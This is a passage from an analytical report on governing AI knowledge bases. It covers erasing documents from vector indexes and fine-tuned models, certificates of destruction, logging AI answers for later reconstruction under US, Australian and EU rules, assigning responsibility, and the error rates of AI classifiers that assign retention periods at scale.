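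The method fails if the key survives. The researchers found that the ordinary delete command in SQLite, a common small database, leaves the key readable in unused parts of the file until something overwrites it. They had found the same fault in the vector databases. They recommend keeping keys in separate, dedicated hardware. Copies of the key may also survive elsewhere, for example in a backup of the key store, and an intruder with full control of the server could read the key from memory before it is destroyed.

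Anyone who copied the embeddings before the encryption can still use them. The researchers score rebuilding the index as no better than soft deletion because an attacker might have copied the index first, but they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that an earlier copy defeats their own method just as completely. Both methods protect only against later theft. Rebuilding took 2.25 seconds in the comparable test, a short enough delay for a small company.

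Encryption also leaves the entry in the graph, where it now points in a random direction. In the researchers' test, searches found 90.4% of the correct top ten results, down from 100%, so the company would still need to remove the encrypted entries from time to time.

In its blockchain guidelines, the EDPB warns that encrypted personal data are still personal data, and that destroying the key makes them unintelligible only until someone breaks the cipher, or not at all if the key has already leaked. NIST, the US standards agency, treats key destruction as an established way to clear storage devices. According to NIST (2025), the current edition of its guide, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), adds advice on destroying the keys themselves and on when keys managed by someone else may be acceptable, which concerns any company whose cloud supplier holds its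 keys.

### Do search results give a deleted document away?

Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga, Chakraborttii and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ghost Echoes* that a deleted record still influences search results, even for someone with no access to the storage, because the graph keeps the shape it took when the record was added.

Researchers filled ChromaDB with 500 invented personal records and tested the deletion of 18 of them on each of three differently built indexes. In each of the 54 trials, they found a query that returned the chosen record first, deleted the record, ran the query again and measured how far the average position of the top five results had moved. The median shift was 0.1522. When they instead deleted a record on a similar subject that had not been among the top five, the shift was 0.0412. Deleting the top-ranked record caused the larger shift in 53 of the 54 trials.

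Removing the first of five results changes the list no matter how thoroughly the software deletes it, because the sixth result moves up. The average then changes too. In the paper's worked example, which uses three points on a plane and no graph, deleting one point and letting another take its place shifts the average by about 0.19.

The control deletes a record that was never in the list, so no other record has to take its place. It therefore can't separate the effect of a replacement from any lasting influence of the deleted record. Mukkuzhi and colleagues define complete erasure as results that match those of an index that never contained the record, which is the right comparison. When they rebuilt the index from scratch without the deleted records, they measured the same shift of 0.1522, with the same margin of error. They concluded that rebuilding doesn't erase a record's influence,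 but the rebuilt index never contained the deleted records, so the identical figure suggests that the whole shift comes from ordinary removal.

Their proposed repair method, which restores the links that existed before the record was added, reduced the shift to 0.0012. If they measured this in the same way, the top five results hardly changed after the first was removed. A proper deletion seems unlikely to have so little effect unless another record was almost identical to the deleted one.

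The control shifted slightly, by 0.0412. With an exact search, deleting a record outside the five results would have left them unchanged and the shift at zero, as it was when the researchers deleted nothing. Deletion may slightly disturb the paths through the graph. That would reduce search accuracy, an effect of the kind Yamashita and colleagues measured, but it wouldn't let anyone recover the deleted record.

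In the paper's tests, across five systems and 270 trials, no deleted record reappeared in the top 40 results. Someone who asks the same questions before and after a deletion may still notice that something is missing, but this is true of any collection, including paper files.

After deleting the warning, the company's records officer can check the results by asking the questions that used to retrieve it and reading the documents that have moved up in its place. One of them may be a scanned duplicate that nobody had listed.

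### Making a trained model forget

If the company fine-tuned a model on its personnel letters, the model has no separate entry for the warning that could be flagged or encrypted. Research on machine unlearning tries to change a trained model so that it behaves as though it had never been trained on certain data. Retraining from scratch without the data guarantees this. Another method takes less computation. It divides the training data among several smaller models, so that deleting a record requires retraining only the model trained on it, but the data must be divided this way from the start.

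Other methods adjust the finished model's parameters until it no longer repeats the unwanted text. This can hide a fact without removing it, and a little further training on related text has sometimes brought it back. Success is also hard to prove, because a tester can show only that the questions they tried did not elicit the fact. In 2026, Chakraborttii and colleagues still described unlearning as requiring a lot of computation, and noted that it does not affect embeddings in an index.

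A company that fine-tunes someone else's model can often remove a document's influence without rebuilding the model. Many fine-tuning methods leave the original parameters unchanged and store the new ones in a small separate file. The company can delete that file, remove the warning from the training data and train again, at a fraction of the cost of building a model. It also has to delete the earlier saved versions, because they were trained on the same letters.

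### What a certificate of destruction would have to list

When a contractor shreds a company's files or wipes its disks, it issues a certificate of destruction. The NIST guide sets out what to record for storage devices, which according to Blancco, a seller of erasure software, includes the manufacturer, model and serial number, and the method and technique of erasure. The guide also distinguishes verification, which confirms that the erasure operation finished, from validation, which confirms that the data are gone. A database message confirming that an entry was deleted is at most verification, and validating the deletion requires someone to check the storage itself.

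A knowledge base has no serial number, and a certificate that covers only the original letter would miss most of the copies. For the warning, the certificate would need to list:

- the file code, the record class and the reason for destruction, here the retention schedule and the request of 1 March 2032
- who approved the destruction, after checking that no legal hold applied
- every place that held a copy, including those with the software supplier, and how the company found them
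- what it did in each place and when, such as rebuilding the index, clearing the cache or rewriting a summary
- if it relied on encryption, where the key and its copies were and how it destroyed them
- how it checked each place, and who did so
- what remains, why, and when it will go

The certificate shouldn't preserve what the company has just erased, so it should use the request number instead of the employee's name and omit any description of the offence. It should also omit the letter's hash, which a company might include to identify the exact file. The EDPB regards even a hash made with a secret key as personal data, and a plain hash would let anyone with a surviving copy confirm that it was her letter.

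Chakraborttii and colleagues' software issues a proof each time it replaces a person's key. The proof records the person's identifier, the old and new key periods and the time, and the company signs it. An auditor can check the signature, but she can't tell from it whether a copy of the key survived, so she would still want to see the list of places and the results of the checks.

The certificate is usually provisional at first because backups still contain the document. If the company deletes the letter on 20 March 2032 and keeps each backup for 90 days, the last backup copy will expire on 18 June. Somebody then has to check that the backup is gone and add the date to the certificate.

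## What records must be kept of the AI system's own work, and who answers for it?

When somebody disputes an AI system's answer, the company needs a record of the answer and evidence of what the system held at the time. A certificate of destruction documents only what has left the system. A saved answer, such as Moffatt's screenshot of the Air Canada chatbot, proves what the company told someone and may be enough to decide who pays. But to learn whether the company should correct a policy, repair its search software or change the model, an investigator has to reconstruct what the system could read when it answered.

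### One disputed answer

Suppose the employee who later sues over her hotel bill asks the assistant on 21 January 2026 how much she can spend on a hotel in Leeds. She stays in Leeds the next night for £150. The limit is £140 until the end of the month, and the company pays nothing towards bills over the limit, so the accounts office refuses her claim on 30 January. She replies that the assistant told her the limit was £150.

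If the company keeps no log, it has only her word. On 3 February the accounts office asks the assistant the same question, and it answers £150. This doesn't confirm her account, because the new limit has applied since 1 February and the assistant would give this answer now whatever it told her in January. Nobody can tell whether she misread the answer, the model got the figure wrong or the system was reading the wrong policy.

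A log that supports a reconstruction might hold this:

| What to record | Entry for her question |
|---|---|
| Question and answer, with the time | 21 January, 10:42. "How much can I spend on a hotel in Leeds?" Answer: up to £150 a night |
| Passages retrieved, with document versions | One sentence from version 4 of the travel policy, in force from 1 February. Nothing from version 3 |
| State of the index | Version 4 added on 20 January at 17:05, version 3 removed a minute later |
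| Model version | Unchanged since November |
| Instructions and settings | Answer only from the passages. Date filter off |
| The user's permissions | All-staff documents, which include both versions |

She was right, and the model made no mistake, because it repeated the only hotel limit it could find. Somebody had saved the new policy over the old one twelve days early, and the date filter that should have held it back was off. If the entries had shown that version 3 was still in the index but the search had missed it, the fault would have been in the retriever. If they had shown that the model received both sentences with their dates and still chose £150, the fault would have been in the model or its instructions. The retrieved passages alone can't distinguish these cases because they don't show what was missing.

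The log also lets the company find everyone else who got an answer from version 4 before 1 February and warn them.

This doesn't require a daily copy of the whole index. If the company keeps a list of when each document entered and left, it can work out the contents for any past moment:

*readable by a user at time t = added ≤ t < removed, and open to a group she belonged to at t*

Engineers already do something similar when they build models. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* recommends giving each dataset and each training run a unique identifier so that a developer can trace the whole process later. It also recommends logging each use of the finished model.

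Asking the system the question again is a poor substitute for the log, even with the old documents restored. Reed Smith notes that the same tool may give materially different outputs from the same prompt, and the supplier may have withdrawn the model by the time of the investigation. An investigator could repeat the question fifty times to learn how often the mistake occurs, but the log is the evidence of what happened on 21 January.

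Live search and agents need longer logs. Live search has no index, so the company has to keep earlier versions of the files. For an agent, the log should list every search it ran and every document it opened. The log should also include the text of any note the agent relied on, since the agent may rewrite that note the next day.

### When US agencies must keep AI material

No general rule requires a private company to keep such a log for a travel assistant. Governments have gone further, because their records laws already require them to document decisions. William Fischer, the US government's acting chief records officer, issued guidance on AI in the National Archives' *Memorandum to Federal Agency Records Officers* (2026), numbered AC 11.2026, on 21 August 2026. The guidance affects many people, since an official cited in FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo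 says* counted more than 3.4 million AI users across government in May.

Under the memo, using an AI platform doesn't in itself create a federal record. The Federal Records Act covers information that an agency made or received in its public business and that it either preserved or ought to preserve, as evidence of its activities or for the value of the information. To apply this to AI, NARA tells agencies to consider whether they:

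- used the material in official business
- relied on it in a decision
- circulated it to others
- integrated it into their systems
- controlled it
- must keep it for business or legal reasons

NARA leaves each agency to decide how many of these are enough. Where the material is stored also matters. If a conversation is only on a supplier's platform, such as ChatGPT or Claude, the agency hasn't necessarily "received" it until somebody downloads or otherwise captures it and uses it officially.

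In one NARA scenario, an employee asks an AI platform early research questions for a white paper, with its history feature on in case she needs to look back. She then changes her topic and never uses, shares or saves the answers, so they are probably not records. In another scenario, an agency keeps a trail of everything its employees do on its AI platform. Keeping the trail doesn't make it a record. But when the security department suspects an employee of misuse, it extracts his trail for a given period and uses it to investigate him. That extract becomes a record and goes into the investigation file.

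How long an agency keeps an AI record depends on the type of record. An email that AI drafted follows the schedule for emails, and a report follows the schedule for reports. Much of the rest may fall under General Records Schedule 5.2, which covers two short-lived classes. Transitory records are those the agency needs for less than about 180 days, and it can destroy them once it no longer needs them. Intermediary records, such as a spreadsheet whose figures have gone into a final report, exist only to help create a later record.

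NARA's general schedules do not cover data that agencies hold solely to train AI, though NARA is considering changing that. Until it does, an agency without its own approved schedule must keep any such data that are records, even if the project is over and the data contain personal details. A vector index may be in a similar position, because the transitory class excludes extracts that change the source so much that they amount to a new data file, and a list of numbers computed from a memo is arguably such a file.

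### An answer that nobody saved

The memo is hardest to apply when an AI answer shaped a decision but wasn't saved. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, gives the example of an official at the Department of Veterans Affairs who asks a RAG system about eligibility standards. She might refuse a veteran's claim because of an answer that misstates the manual, then write the letter in her own words and close the window, leaving no record of the question or the answer in any file.

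Most of NARA's considerations suggest that the answer is a record. She used it in official business and relied on it, and the agency may need it if the veteran appeals. But NARA's list of likely records includes prompts and outputs only if someone captured and saved them in an agency system, and she didn't save them. If she used a public chatbot, a lawyer could argue that the agency never received the answer.

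The Act itself is broader, since it also covers information that is "appropriate for preservation". NARA says this means material the agency should keep even if it has no policy for doing so. An answer that decided a veteran's claim surely qualifies, so the better reading is that it was a record and the agency lost it. An agency that prefers the other conclusion could still quote the memo to support it.

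Suppose instead that she had saved it. NARA's memo describes an intermediary record as one used to create a later record, which the agency may destroy once the later one exists. From this summary, she might wrongly conclude that she can delete the answer as soon as she has written the letter. NARA's *General Records Schedule 5.2* (2023) sets a further condition for both transitory and intermediary records, that nobody needs the record to "initiate, sustain, evaluate, or provide evidence of decision-making". NARA's *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 5.2, Transitory and Intermediary Records* (2023) also excludes early versions that show how someone reached a decision if the final record doesn't. The letter gives her conclusion but not the misreading that led to it, so she should keep the answer with the veteran's claim for as long as the agency keeps the claim.

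If the AI's answer is already gone, she can still write a note for the file. NARA expects agencies to document substantive decisions made in conversation, and a lost AI answer is like an unrecorded phone call. Her note will be weaker evidence than a log because she is writing from memory, possibly after learning that she was wrong.

### Criticism of the American approach

Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) argue in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies that fail to record their AI interactions in effect shield their decisions from oversight. The veteran's case supports their argument. If an official saves her prompts, Congress, a court or a journalist can ask for them, but a less careful colleague leaves them nothing to ask for. On social media, Marcum (2026) added that the public doesn't appear to have had a chance to comment on the policy.

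In NARA's defence, records law has never required officials to keep every rough note or search. The schedule's examples of transitory records include one-off queries on electronic systems, and millions of people asking AI to shorten their emails would produce a lot of material not worth keeping. But an ordinary search leads to a document that still exists afterwards, whereas an AI answer that an official relied on may exist only in that conversation.

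Democracy Forward, a legal group that opposes the Trump administration, asked agencies for their instructions to AI systems and the results. The Department of Veterans Affairs released records confirming that it had used AI in repealing guidance documents. For work like that, the prompt is probably the closest thing to a statement of why an agency repealed one document and kept another. A separate law governs the president's records. Dille (2026), in *Trump’s AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records*, reports that two senior House Democrats are pressing for records of the president's AI use.

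Some state and local governments already treat prompts more like other public records. The UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* advises North Carolina officials that retention rules apply to both AI outputs and records of the prompts. *Public Records Act Meets AI* (2026), from the CSDA, an association of Californian local agencies, describes how Cascade PBS journalists used public records requests to obtain the ChatGPT logs of city officials in Washington state. Staff had used ChatGPT to draft mayoral letters, policy documents and emails to residents, and some of its wording appeared in what the cities sent out.

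### The Australian alternative

The National Archives of Australia, by contrast, treats any AI content that an agency creates or receives as a Commonwealth record. Officials therefore only have to decide how long to keep it, and the archive tells them to base that decision on risk.

Agencies can delete most drafts and prompts behind routine work once nobody needs them, under a rule that lets them discard low-value material without special permission. They must save an output in a proper records system if it supports a high-value or sensitive record, if someone relied on it for a decision, or if it is the main evidence that something happened. They may also need to keep the prompts and source data for that output, and should link them to it. AI systems generally don't count as a place to keep records. If staff file an AI-written transcript without checking it, they should state in its title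 or notes that AI generated it and that nobody has confirmed the content.

If the software can't save a prompt, the archive also says the agency should at least list the sources in the record's metadata. If the agency's own risk assessment found that it needs the prompt as evidence, and the prompt can't be kept, the agency should reconsider whether to use AI for that task. NARA's memo has no equivalent to this second rule, which is the most useful in either document because it makes an agency think about evidence before it buys a system.

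Under the Australian advice, the answer in the veteran's claim was a record from the moment the system produced it. Someone relied on it, and losing it was a failure. But the official could still close the window without saving the answer. The archive expects most prompts not to be kept, and it asks the people who create AI records to recognise the exceptions at the time, when a bad answer can look just like a good one. Automatic logging deals with this problem better than either government's definition does.

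### Paradata

A log can show that the date filter was off when the employee asked about her hotel, but not why. Archivists have proposed keeping paradata for this. Franks's *In the Pursuit of Archival Accountability* gives the InterPARES Trust AI project's working definition of paradata, which covers the procedures and tools used to create and process information, and the people who carried out those procedures. Unlike metadata, which describes the document, paradata describes the process that made or changed it.

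Franks also distinguishes paradata from explainable AI, which tries to find out why a tool produced a given output from given inputs. Paradata covers why and how an organisation used the tool in a particular setting, and with what effect. Her examples of technical paradata include the models the organisation tested and chose, their performance, the logs, the training data and the supplier's documentation. Organisational examples include policies, design plans, staff training and impact assessments.

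In the hotel case, the paradata might be a change request from December. The system operator had found that the filter was hiding 300 procedures because nobody had entered their dates, so he switched it off, with his manager's agreement, until the departments could fill them in. Somebody now has to complete the register before the filter is turned back on, or those procedures will disappear from the assistant's answers.

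Archivists want the same scrutiny for their own work. *AI in Archival Science* (2024), a review, reports the argument of Davet, Hamidzadeh and Franks that paradata could help people evaluate how archives arrange and describe their collections, and correct poor decisions. NARA's memo never uses the word "paradata", but its appendix names schedules for documents on the design, testing, maintenance and audit of AI tools. Agencies therefore have rules for much of this material, but they lack a way to link these documents to an individual answer from the AI system. Including a version number for the system's settings in each log entry would provide that link.

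The term "paradata" is too broad to tell an organisation what to keep if it covers AI policies, training courses and server logs alike. Franks wrote in 2023 that the boundaries between records, documentation, metadata and paradata still had to be settled, along with guidance on what to collect for each use of a system. For a knowledge base, a sensible minimum would be the test results from before launch and a dated entry for each change to the sources, settings or model, with the reason and the approver's name.

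### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logging only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under *Article 12*, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people notice when a system becomes dangerous or changes substantially, and help them monitor it in use.

The provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can override both periods.

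These duties don't apply yet. Lawmakers postponed them in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because the technical standards were late.

| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products, or their safety components | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities that were already in use | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

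A private company's existing system comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. A company could install a recruitment tool in November 2027, leave its design alone and never have to meet the logging duty.

An assistant that quotes the hotel limit is almost certainly not high-risk. The personnel officers' assistant might become high-risk if the company used it to recommend promotions or dismissals. Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 specifies what each log entry must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera against a watchlist. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which reference database the system checked, the input that produced a match and who verified the result. The reference database is what the system could read, so here the law requires something close to a reconstruction. A company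 that wants to explain its assistant's answers would do well to log the same items and the document versions.

### Who decides and who answers

The company is responsible to the employee with the hotel bill no matter what went wrong, as Air Canada was for its chatbot. Within the company, who is responsible depends on what went wrong, so the company has to settle who does what before a dispute.

| Role | Decides | Answers for |
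|---|---|---|
| Record owner, such as the finance department for the travel policy | What the assistant may read from its files, and when each version takes effect | Wrong, missing or premature documents |
| Records officer | How long to keep logs and saved answers, and how to apply holds | Evidence that is missing, or kept too long |
| System operator, usually the IT department | Filters, permissions, logging and model changes | Faults in search, access or logs |
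| Supplier | How the software and model work | Defects, and the duties in its contract and in law |

In the hotel dispute, finance answers for replacing the file twelve days early, and IT answers for running the system without the filter. If the log had been missing because somebody set its retention period to a week, the records officer would have had to explain that. The supplier would be involved only if the filter had been on and had failed.

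Governments divide responsibility for these records differently. According to ExecutiveGov, a US Army memo of August 2025 requires application and system owners to capture and manage AI records, including prompts. The Australian archive relies more on the staff who create or receive AI material, and makes them responsible for checking it. A system owner can save every conversation automatically, but only the official using the system knows which one she relied on to decide a claim. The best division is probably for the operator to keep a log of everything for a short time and for the user to mark the answers she acted on.

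Reed Smith recommends involving the IT, legal, compliance and records departments, and argues that no single function can own AI governance. That is reasonable when a company is writing its policy, but if a committee is responsible when something goes wrong, its members can easily avoid individual responsibility. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, the main association for privacy professionals, says that an organisational chart doesn't prove that anybody oversees a system. It calls for evidence of a named reviewer with authority to decide, a trigger for stepping in, a route for escalating problems and a record of what happened.

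Records held by suppliers are the most likely gap. In EPIC's *Generative AI could raise questions for federal records laws* (2024), Enid Zhou, a lawyer at a digital rights group, examined a contract clause between OpenAI and the Department of Homeland Security. She asked whether an agency could find and search records held in a company's own storage when somebody requests them. The AI Act could allow the same problem because it requires providers and deployers to keep logs only if they control them. A contract should therefore state who stores the logs and for how long, let the customer export them, and require notice before the supplier changes the model.

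### Logs and personal data

A log that can explain an answer also shows what employees are worried about, because they ask about sick pay, pregnancy and how to complain about a manager. The GDPR requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. The U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection, and Freedom of Information* (2025) requires system owners to be able to retrieve prompts that count as government records when the public requests them. It also requires personnel to minimise the data they collect and avoid prompts that could expose sensitive information.

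Another drawback of keeping records of AI use is that they can become evidence against an employee, as in NARA's second scenario. Staff who expect this may stop asking the assistant awkward questions, or ask a chatbot on their own phones, where the employer has no log.

Companies also have a self-interested reason to delete logs, which is that the logs can be used against them in court. Reed Smith notes that courts increasingly treat prompts, responses and activity logs as evidence that parties must hand over. It recommends short retention periods for AI drafts and convenience summaries, and legal holds that cover the tools, the logs and even employees' personal accounts. This is sound advice, but a company that deletes its logs every week also makes it nearly impossible for anyone to prove a complaint. If it cites privacy as the reason, it is fair to ask whether the people in the logs would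 have wanted them deleted so soon.

The company could meet most of these concerns by keeping all log entries for a short time and a few for much longer. It could log every answer for six months, which datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging Under the EU AI Act* describes as a legal baseline for retention schedules. These logs would hold identifiers of the retrieved passages instead of their text, and user codes instead of names, with the key to the codes in a separate file that few people can open. When someone disputes an answer, or uses one in a decision about a person, a button would copy the full entry into the relevant case file. The copy would include the text of the passages, in case the company later destroys the source documents, and would be kept for as long as the case file.

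The arrangement depends on people complaining in time, so each refusal letter should tell them that they can ask for the log and when it will expire. The employee with the hotel bill complained at once, so the accounts office copied her log entry into her expense claim, which the lawyers put under legal hold when she sued in December 2031. The log entries for her other questions from that month expired in July 2026. If she had first mentioned the assistant in her lawsuit, the entry would have been gone for more than five years, and the company would have had nothing to check her account against.

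## Can this work be done at the scale of a modern organisation?

Nearly every control described so far depends on somebody knowing what kind of document a file is. A retention schedule only works on files that have been classified, and a search filter can exclude outdated policies only if someone has recorded which ones are still in force. After fifteen years, a company of 800 people could easily have ten million emails, drafts, scans and spreadsheets, most of which nobody has classified.

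Records management has traditionally relied on whoever wrote or received a document to file it correctly. Most people never did so consistently, which is the strongest practical objection to governing AI this way. *AI in Archival Science* describes staff as refiling email infrequently and haphazardly, and rarely in a way that meets retention requirements.

Organisations can no longer clear the backlog of unclassified files by hand. If a records officer needed 30 seconds to open a file, recognise it and choose a class, ten million files would take about 83,000 hours, or roughly 50 years of full-time work. Governments have the same problem on a larger scale. *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records* (2020) predicted that the larger US agencies would accumulate tens or hundreds of millions of emails. Archives New Zealand's *Archives in the Cloud Proof of Concept Report* acknowledges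 that people can no longer sort through all of a government's information manually.

### How well records programmes worked before AI

NARA has asked US federal agencies to assess their own records programmes since 2009. In an early round, nearly 79% of almost 250 agencies were at risk of improperly destroying records, especially email, according to Federal News Network's *eRecords at risk* (2010).

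Progress since then has been slow. NARA sorts agencies into low, moderate and high risk. The low-risk share rose from 34% in 2014 (NARA's *2015 Records Management Self-Assessment Report*) to 44% in 2024 (NARA's *Federal Agency Records Management 2024 Annual Report*), while the high-risk share fell from 20% to 10%.

These scores are based on the agencies' own answers, and NARA found some of those answers wrong when it checked. For example, 55% of agencies said they had approval to manage chats and other electronic messages under a general schedule written for email, but 47% of those agencies had answered incorrectly.

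In 2024 agencies were keeping some records too long and losing others too early. When searching for requested documents, 46% found records that they should already have destroyed and now had to hand over. NARA handled 86 cases of unauthorised disposal, which includes loss and alteration, at 47 agencies, although 97% of the senior officials responsible for records had said that they protected records against it. Only 34% of agencies had fully working systems to capture and classify all their permanent records.

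Results in New South Wales are similar. *NSW Agencies Lose Ground On High-Value Records*, in the Australian trade magazine IDM, reports that some public offices claimed a level of maturity without meeting its criteria, and that others had no documented procedure for disposing of records.

Governments have legal duties and specialist staff that many companies lack, so most companies probably do no better.

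One way records managers coped with scale before AI was to stop asking people to file. Under an approach called Capstone, a US agency decides how long to keep email based on the account holder's job. It keeps its most senior officials' email permanently and everyone else's for a fixed period. By 2024, 71% of agencies said they had an approved Capstone schedule, and email was their best area, with 77% at low risk. That score mostly shows that agencies follow a rule that is easy to follow. Capstone keeps a director's trivial emails permanently along with the important ones, and an AI assistant can't use it to find which of her emails states the current travel rule.

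### How well software assigns classes and retention periods

Records managers now hope that AI can do the filing. There is much less research on this than on using AI to search archives. From more than 2,000 articles, the review in *AI in Archival Science* selected 45, nearly all from 2019 to 2023. Seventeen dealt with finding records and only two with retention and disposition. In one of the two, Modiba studied a South African research council and found that AI could identify records for retention or disposal under the council's schedules. The other, by Rolan and colleagues, described projects that classified emails and removed duplicates. The review gives no error rate for either.

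Archivists in New South Wales had already measured accuracy. Their internal pilot used 42,653 files that staff had classified by hand under an official disposal authority, the state's term for an approved retention schedule, so they could compare the software's choices with a person's. They then tried the model on another department's files. The case study of that external pilot (2018) reports scores of 0.69 to 0.79, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 25,568 files. Scores were close to 0.9 on one smaller selection. The archivists left the department's dominant class out of the main test because software can look accurate by always guessing the most common class.

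An Australian agency later did about as well with commercial software. IDM's *Australian Human Rights Commission adopts machine learning* reports that the commission's model was 80% accurate after its initial training, which means it put one record in five in the wrong class. The commission at first ran the model alongside fixed rules.

Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *ArcGPT*, built a language model for archives and tested it on choosing retention periods, among other tasks. They used a Chinese government body's scanned files, which archival science students had labelled. ArcGPT chose the right retention period for 84.4% of 250 test files. The paper's text contradicts its table on which model did best, and these figures come from the table.

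The published scores imply that the models chose between two retention classes and that one class was correct for 153 of the files. A model that always chose that class would have been right 61% of the time.

| Model | Files correct | Missed files in the larger class | Files wrongly put in the larger class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcGPT | 211 of 250 | 30 | 9 |
| BERT, an older type of language model | 186 of 250 | 7 | 57 |

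Zhang and colleagues don't say which class is the larger one. If the larger class has the longer retention period, ArcGPT's errors would have led to 30 files being destroyed too early and BERT's to only 7, although BERT made more mistakes overall. If it has the shorter period, the figures would be 9 for ArcGPT and 57 for BERT. An organisation choosing between the two models would need this information more than the accuracy figure.

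Newer models do much better on a related task. In *From Data Room to Report*, Hübers, Uedelhoven and colleagues (2026) gave language models 149 documents from two real German company deals and asked them to classify each document as one of 72 types. The models had a description of each type but no examples. When GPT-5.4 reasoned before answering, its first choice was right 98.1% of the time for one deal and 95.2% for the other. Without reasoning, it scored 84.2% and 90.4%. The smallest model, also without reasoning, scored 66.5% and 72.6%.

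GPT-5.4 with reasoning therefore made about five mistakes in 149 documents. With so few documents, its true error rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 8%. Stronger models have come out since and may well make fewer mistakes.

A document's type only partly determines its retention class. An employment contract is easy to recognise, but its retention period starts when the employee leaves, and the contract doesn't contain that date. The software would have to look it up in the personnel system and check whether the lawyers have placed a hold on the contract.

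IDM's *A Case Study of Automated Records Management in Government* describes a better way to test such software. The account comes from Castlepoint, which sells the classification system being tested, but the design is sound. The company ran its system on an Australian agency's old shared drive, which the agency had spent two years classifying by hand. A qualified records manager then classified a random sample without seeing the software's results or the agency's. Any organisation could run the same test on its own files, and should, because accuracy on German deal documents is weak evidence of accuracy on fifteen years of a warehouse's email.

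### What a small error rate does to ten million files

Speed and cost are no longer the obstacle. Migliorini Filho, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *Vidya*, used language models to describe digitised historical records, and estimate that this cuts the work from decades to days. *A Comparative Benchmark of Large Language Models* (2025) labelled wind turbine maintenance logs at a cost of a few dollars for hundreds of records. At roughly a cent each, labelling ten million files would cost about $100,000, though office documents are often longer than maintenance logs and could cost more.

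The errors are harder to deal with. Suppose the company still needs two million of its ten million files and could destroy the other eight million. It uses a classifier that mislabels 2% of the files in each group, a slightly lower error rate than GPT-5.4's across the two deals.

| | Files the company still needs | Files it no longer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 2,000,000 | 8,000,000 |
| Classifier right | 1,960,000 kept | 7,840,000 destroyed |
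| Classifier wrong | 40,000 destroyed | 160,000 kept |

If the company is sued, it has to produce the 160,000 files it wrongly keeps. Keeping them may also break data protection law, and the AI assistant may quote them. The company can still find and delete these files next year, but it can't recover the 40,000 it destroyed. Most of those were probably unimportant, but they could include the only signed copy of a lease or the safety inspection that would have won a court case.

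Checking a small sample can easily miss the problem. About 0.5% of the files marked for destruction are ones the company needs, so a random sample of 200 would contain one on average. More than a third of such samples would contain none, and the records officer might then conclude that the classifier had made no mistakes.

A company can work out how certain it should be before it destroys a file. Let *p* be the probability that the company still needs the file, *D* the cost of destroying a file it needs, and *K* the cost of keeping one it doesn't. Destroying the file has an expected cost of *p* × *D*, and keeping it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *K*. Destruction is therefore the cheaper choice only if:

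*p* < *K* / (*K* + *D*)

If losing a needed file is a thousand times as bad as keeping a useless one, deleting a file is justified only when *p*, the probability that it is needed, is below about 0.1%. A classifier that is 99% sure a file is useless does not meet that threshold.

The company also can't rely on the classifier's own confidence estimates. In the wind turbine study, most models were highly confident even when they agreed only moderately with one another. The company has to measure the error rate itself. If a person checks 3,000 randomly chosen files marked for destruction and finds no mistakes, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand are marked wrongly. At a minute per file, this takes 50 hours, which a records department can manage.

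Some classification errors do no harm, such as filing a travel claim as a training claim when the company keeps both for seven years. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) found something similar in the memory of AI agents, where each category of fact has its own expiry rules. When three other models reclassified a sample of 200 facts, they agreed with the original labels more than 85% of the time in the five categories with the most distinctive rules, and the disagreements were concentrated where the rules were nearly the same. Agreement between models doesn't prove accuracy, and the category for financial facts scored only 0.67 on another measure. Even so, the pattern suggests testing a classifier on how often it gets the retention period wrong, and by how many years, instead of on how often it picks the wrong label.

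It also suggests using fewer retention periods. A schedule with 20 periods gives the software fewer chances to make a harmful mistake than one with 300. But a company that lumps classes together and applies the longest period to all of them would repeat a mistake that European regulators have criticised.

### Which decisions should still go to a person

A person should define the classes of records and decide how long each class is kept, because each of those decisions covers thousands of files and has to rest on a law or a business need. A person should also place and lift legal holds, and sign any refusal to erase someone's data. These decisions are rare and have large consequences, so scale doesn't justify automating them.

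A named person must also approve destruction, but can do so batch by batch. The software proposes a batch, such as all expense claims paid in 2026, and the records officer checks a sample before approving it. She should check every file in classes where a single loss would be serious, such as property deeds. The company can also move each batch to a store that the AI assistant can't read and wait six months before destroying it. If someone asks for a file in that time, the company can restore it and check whether the classifier mislabelled it. The company needs to include the six months in its retention schedule, because it still holds any personal data in the batch.

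Sending every doubtful file to a person would take too long. If only 5% of the ten million files were doubtful, a person would have to check 500,000, which at a minute each would take about five years of full-time work. Referring whole folders makes more sense. If the software's classification of a folder conflicts with the folder's name, one person who knows the department can settle the matter for all its files at once. When a single file does need checking, the software should show its two best guesses. In one of the German deals, GPT-5.4 without reasoning had the right type among its first two suggestions 98.7% of the time, while its first suggestion was right 84.2% of the time.

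Deciding what the AI assistant may read is a better job for software, because mistakes are usually easy to reverse, except with sensitive material. Suppose 10,000 of the ten million files contain something about an employee's health or conduct. Software that catches 98% of them leaves 200 that any colleague could find, and nobody can undo the disclosure once a colleague has read one. The company should therefore exclude all of the personnel department's case files and use the software only to look for similar files stored elsewhere.

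Public bodies have been slow to hand over even the easier decisions to AI. In 2024, 28% of US agencies were exploring or developing AI for records management, including for choosing the right retention schedule. NARA's list of its own AI uses includes searching for records of Amelia Earhart's last flight and tagging about two million digital records for museum visitors. Automatic classification is still a planned pilot, and none of the listed uses involves deciding what to keep or destroy.

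### What six large German companies do

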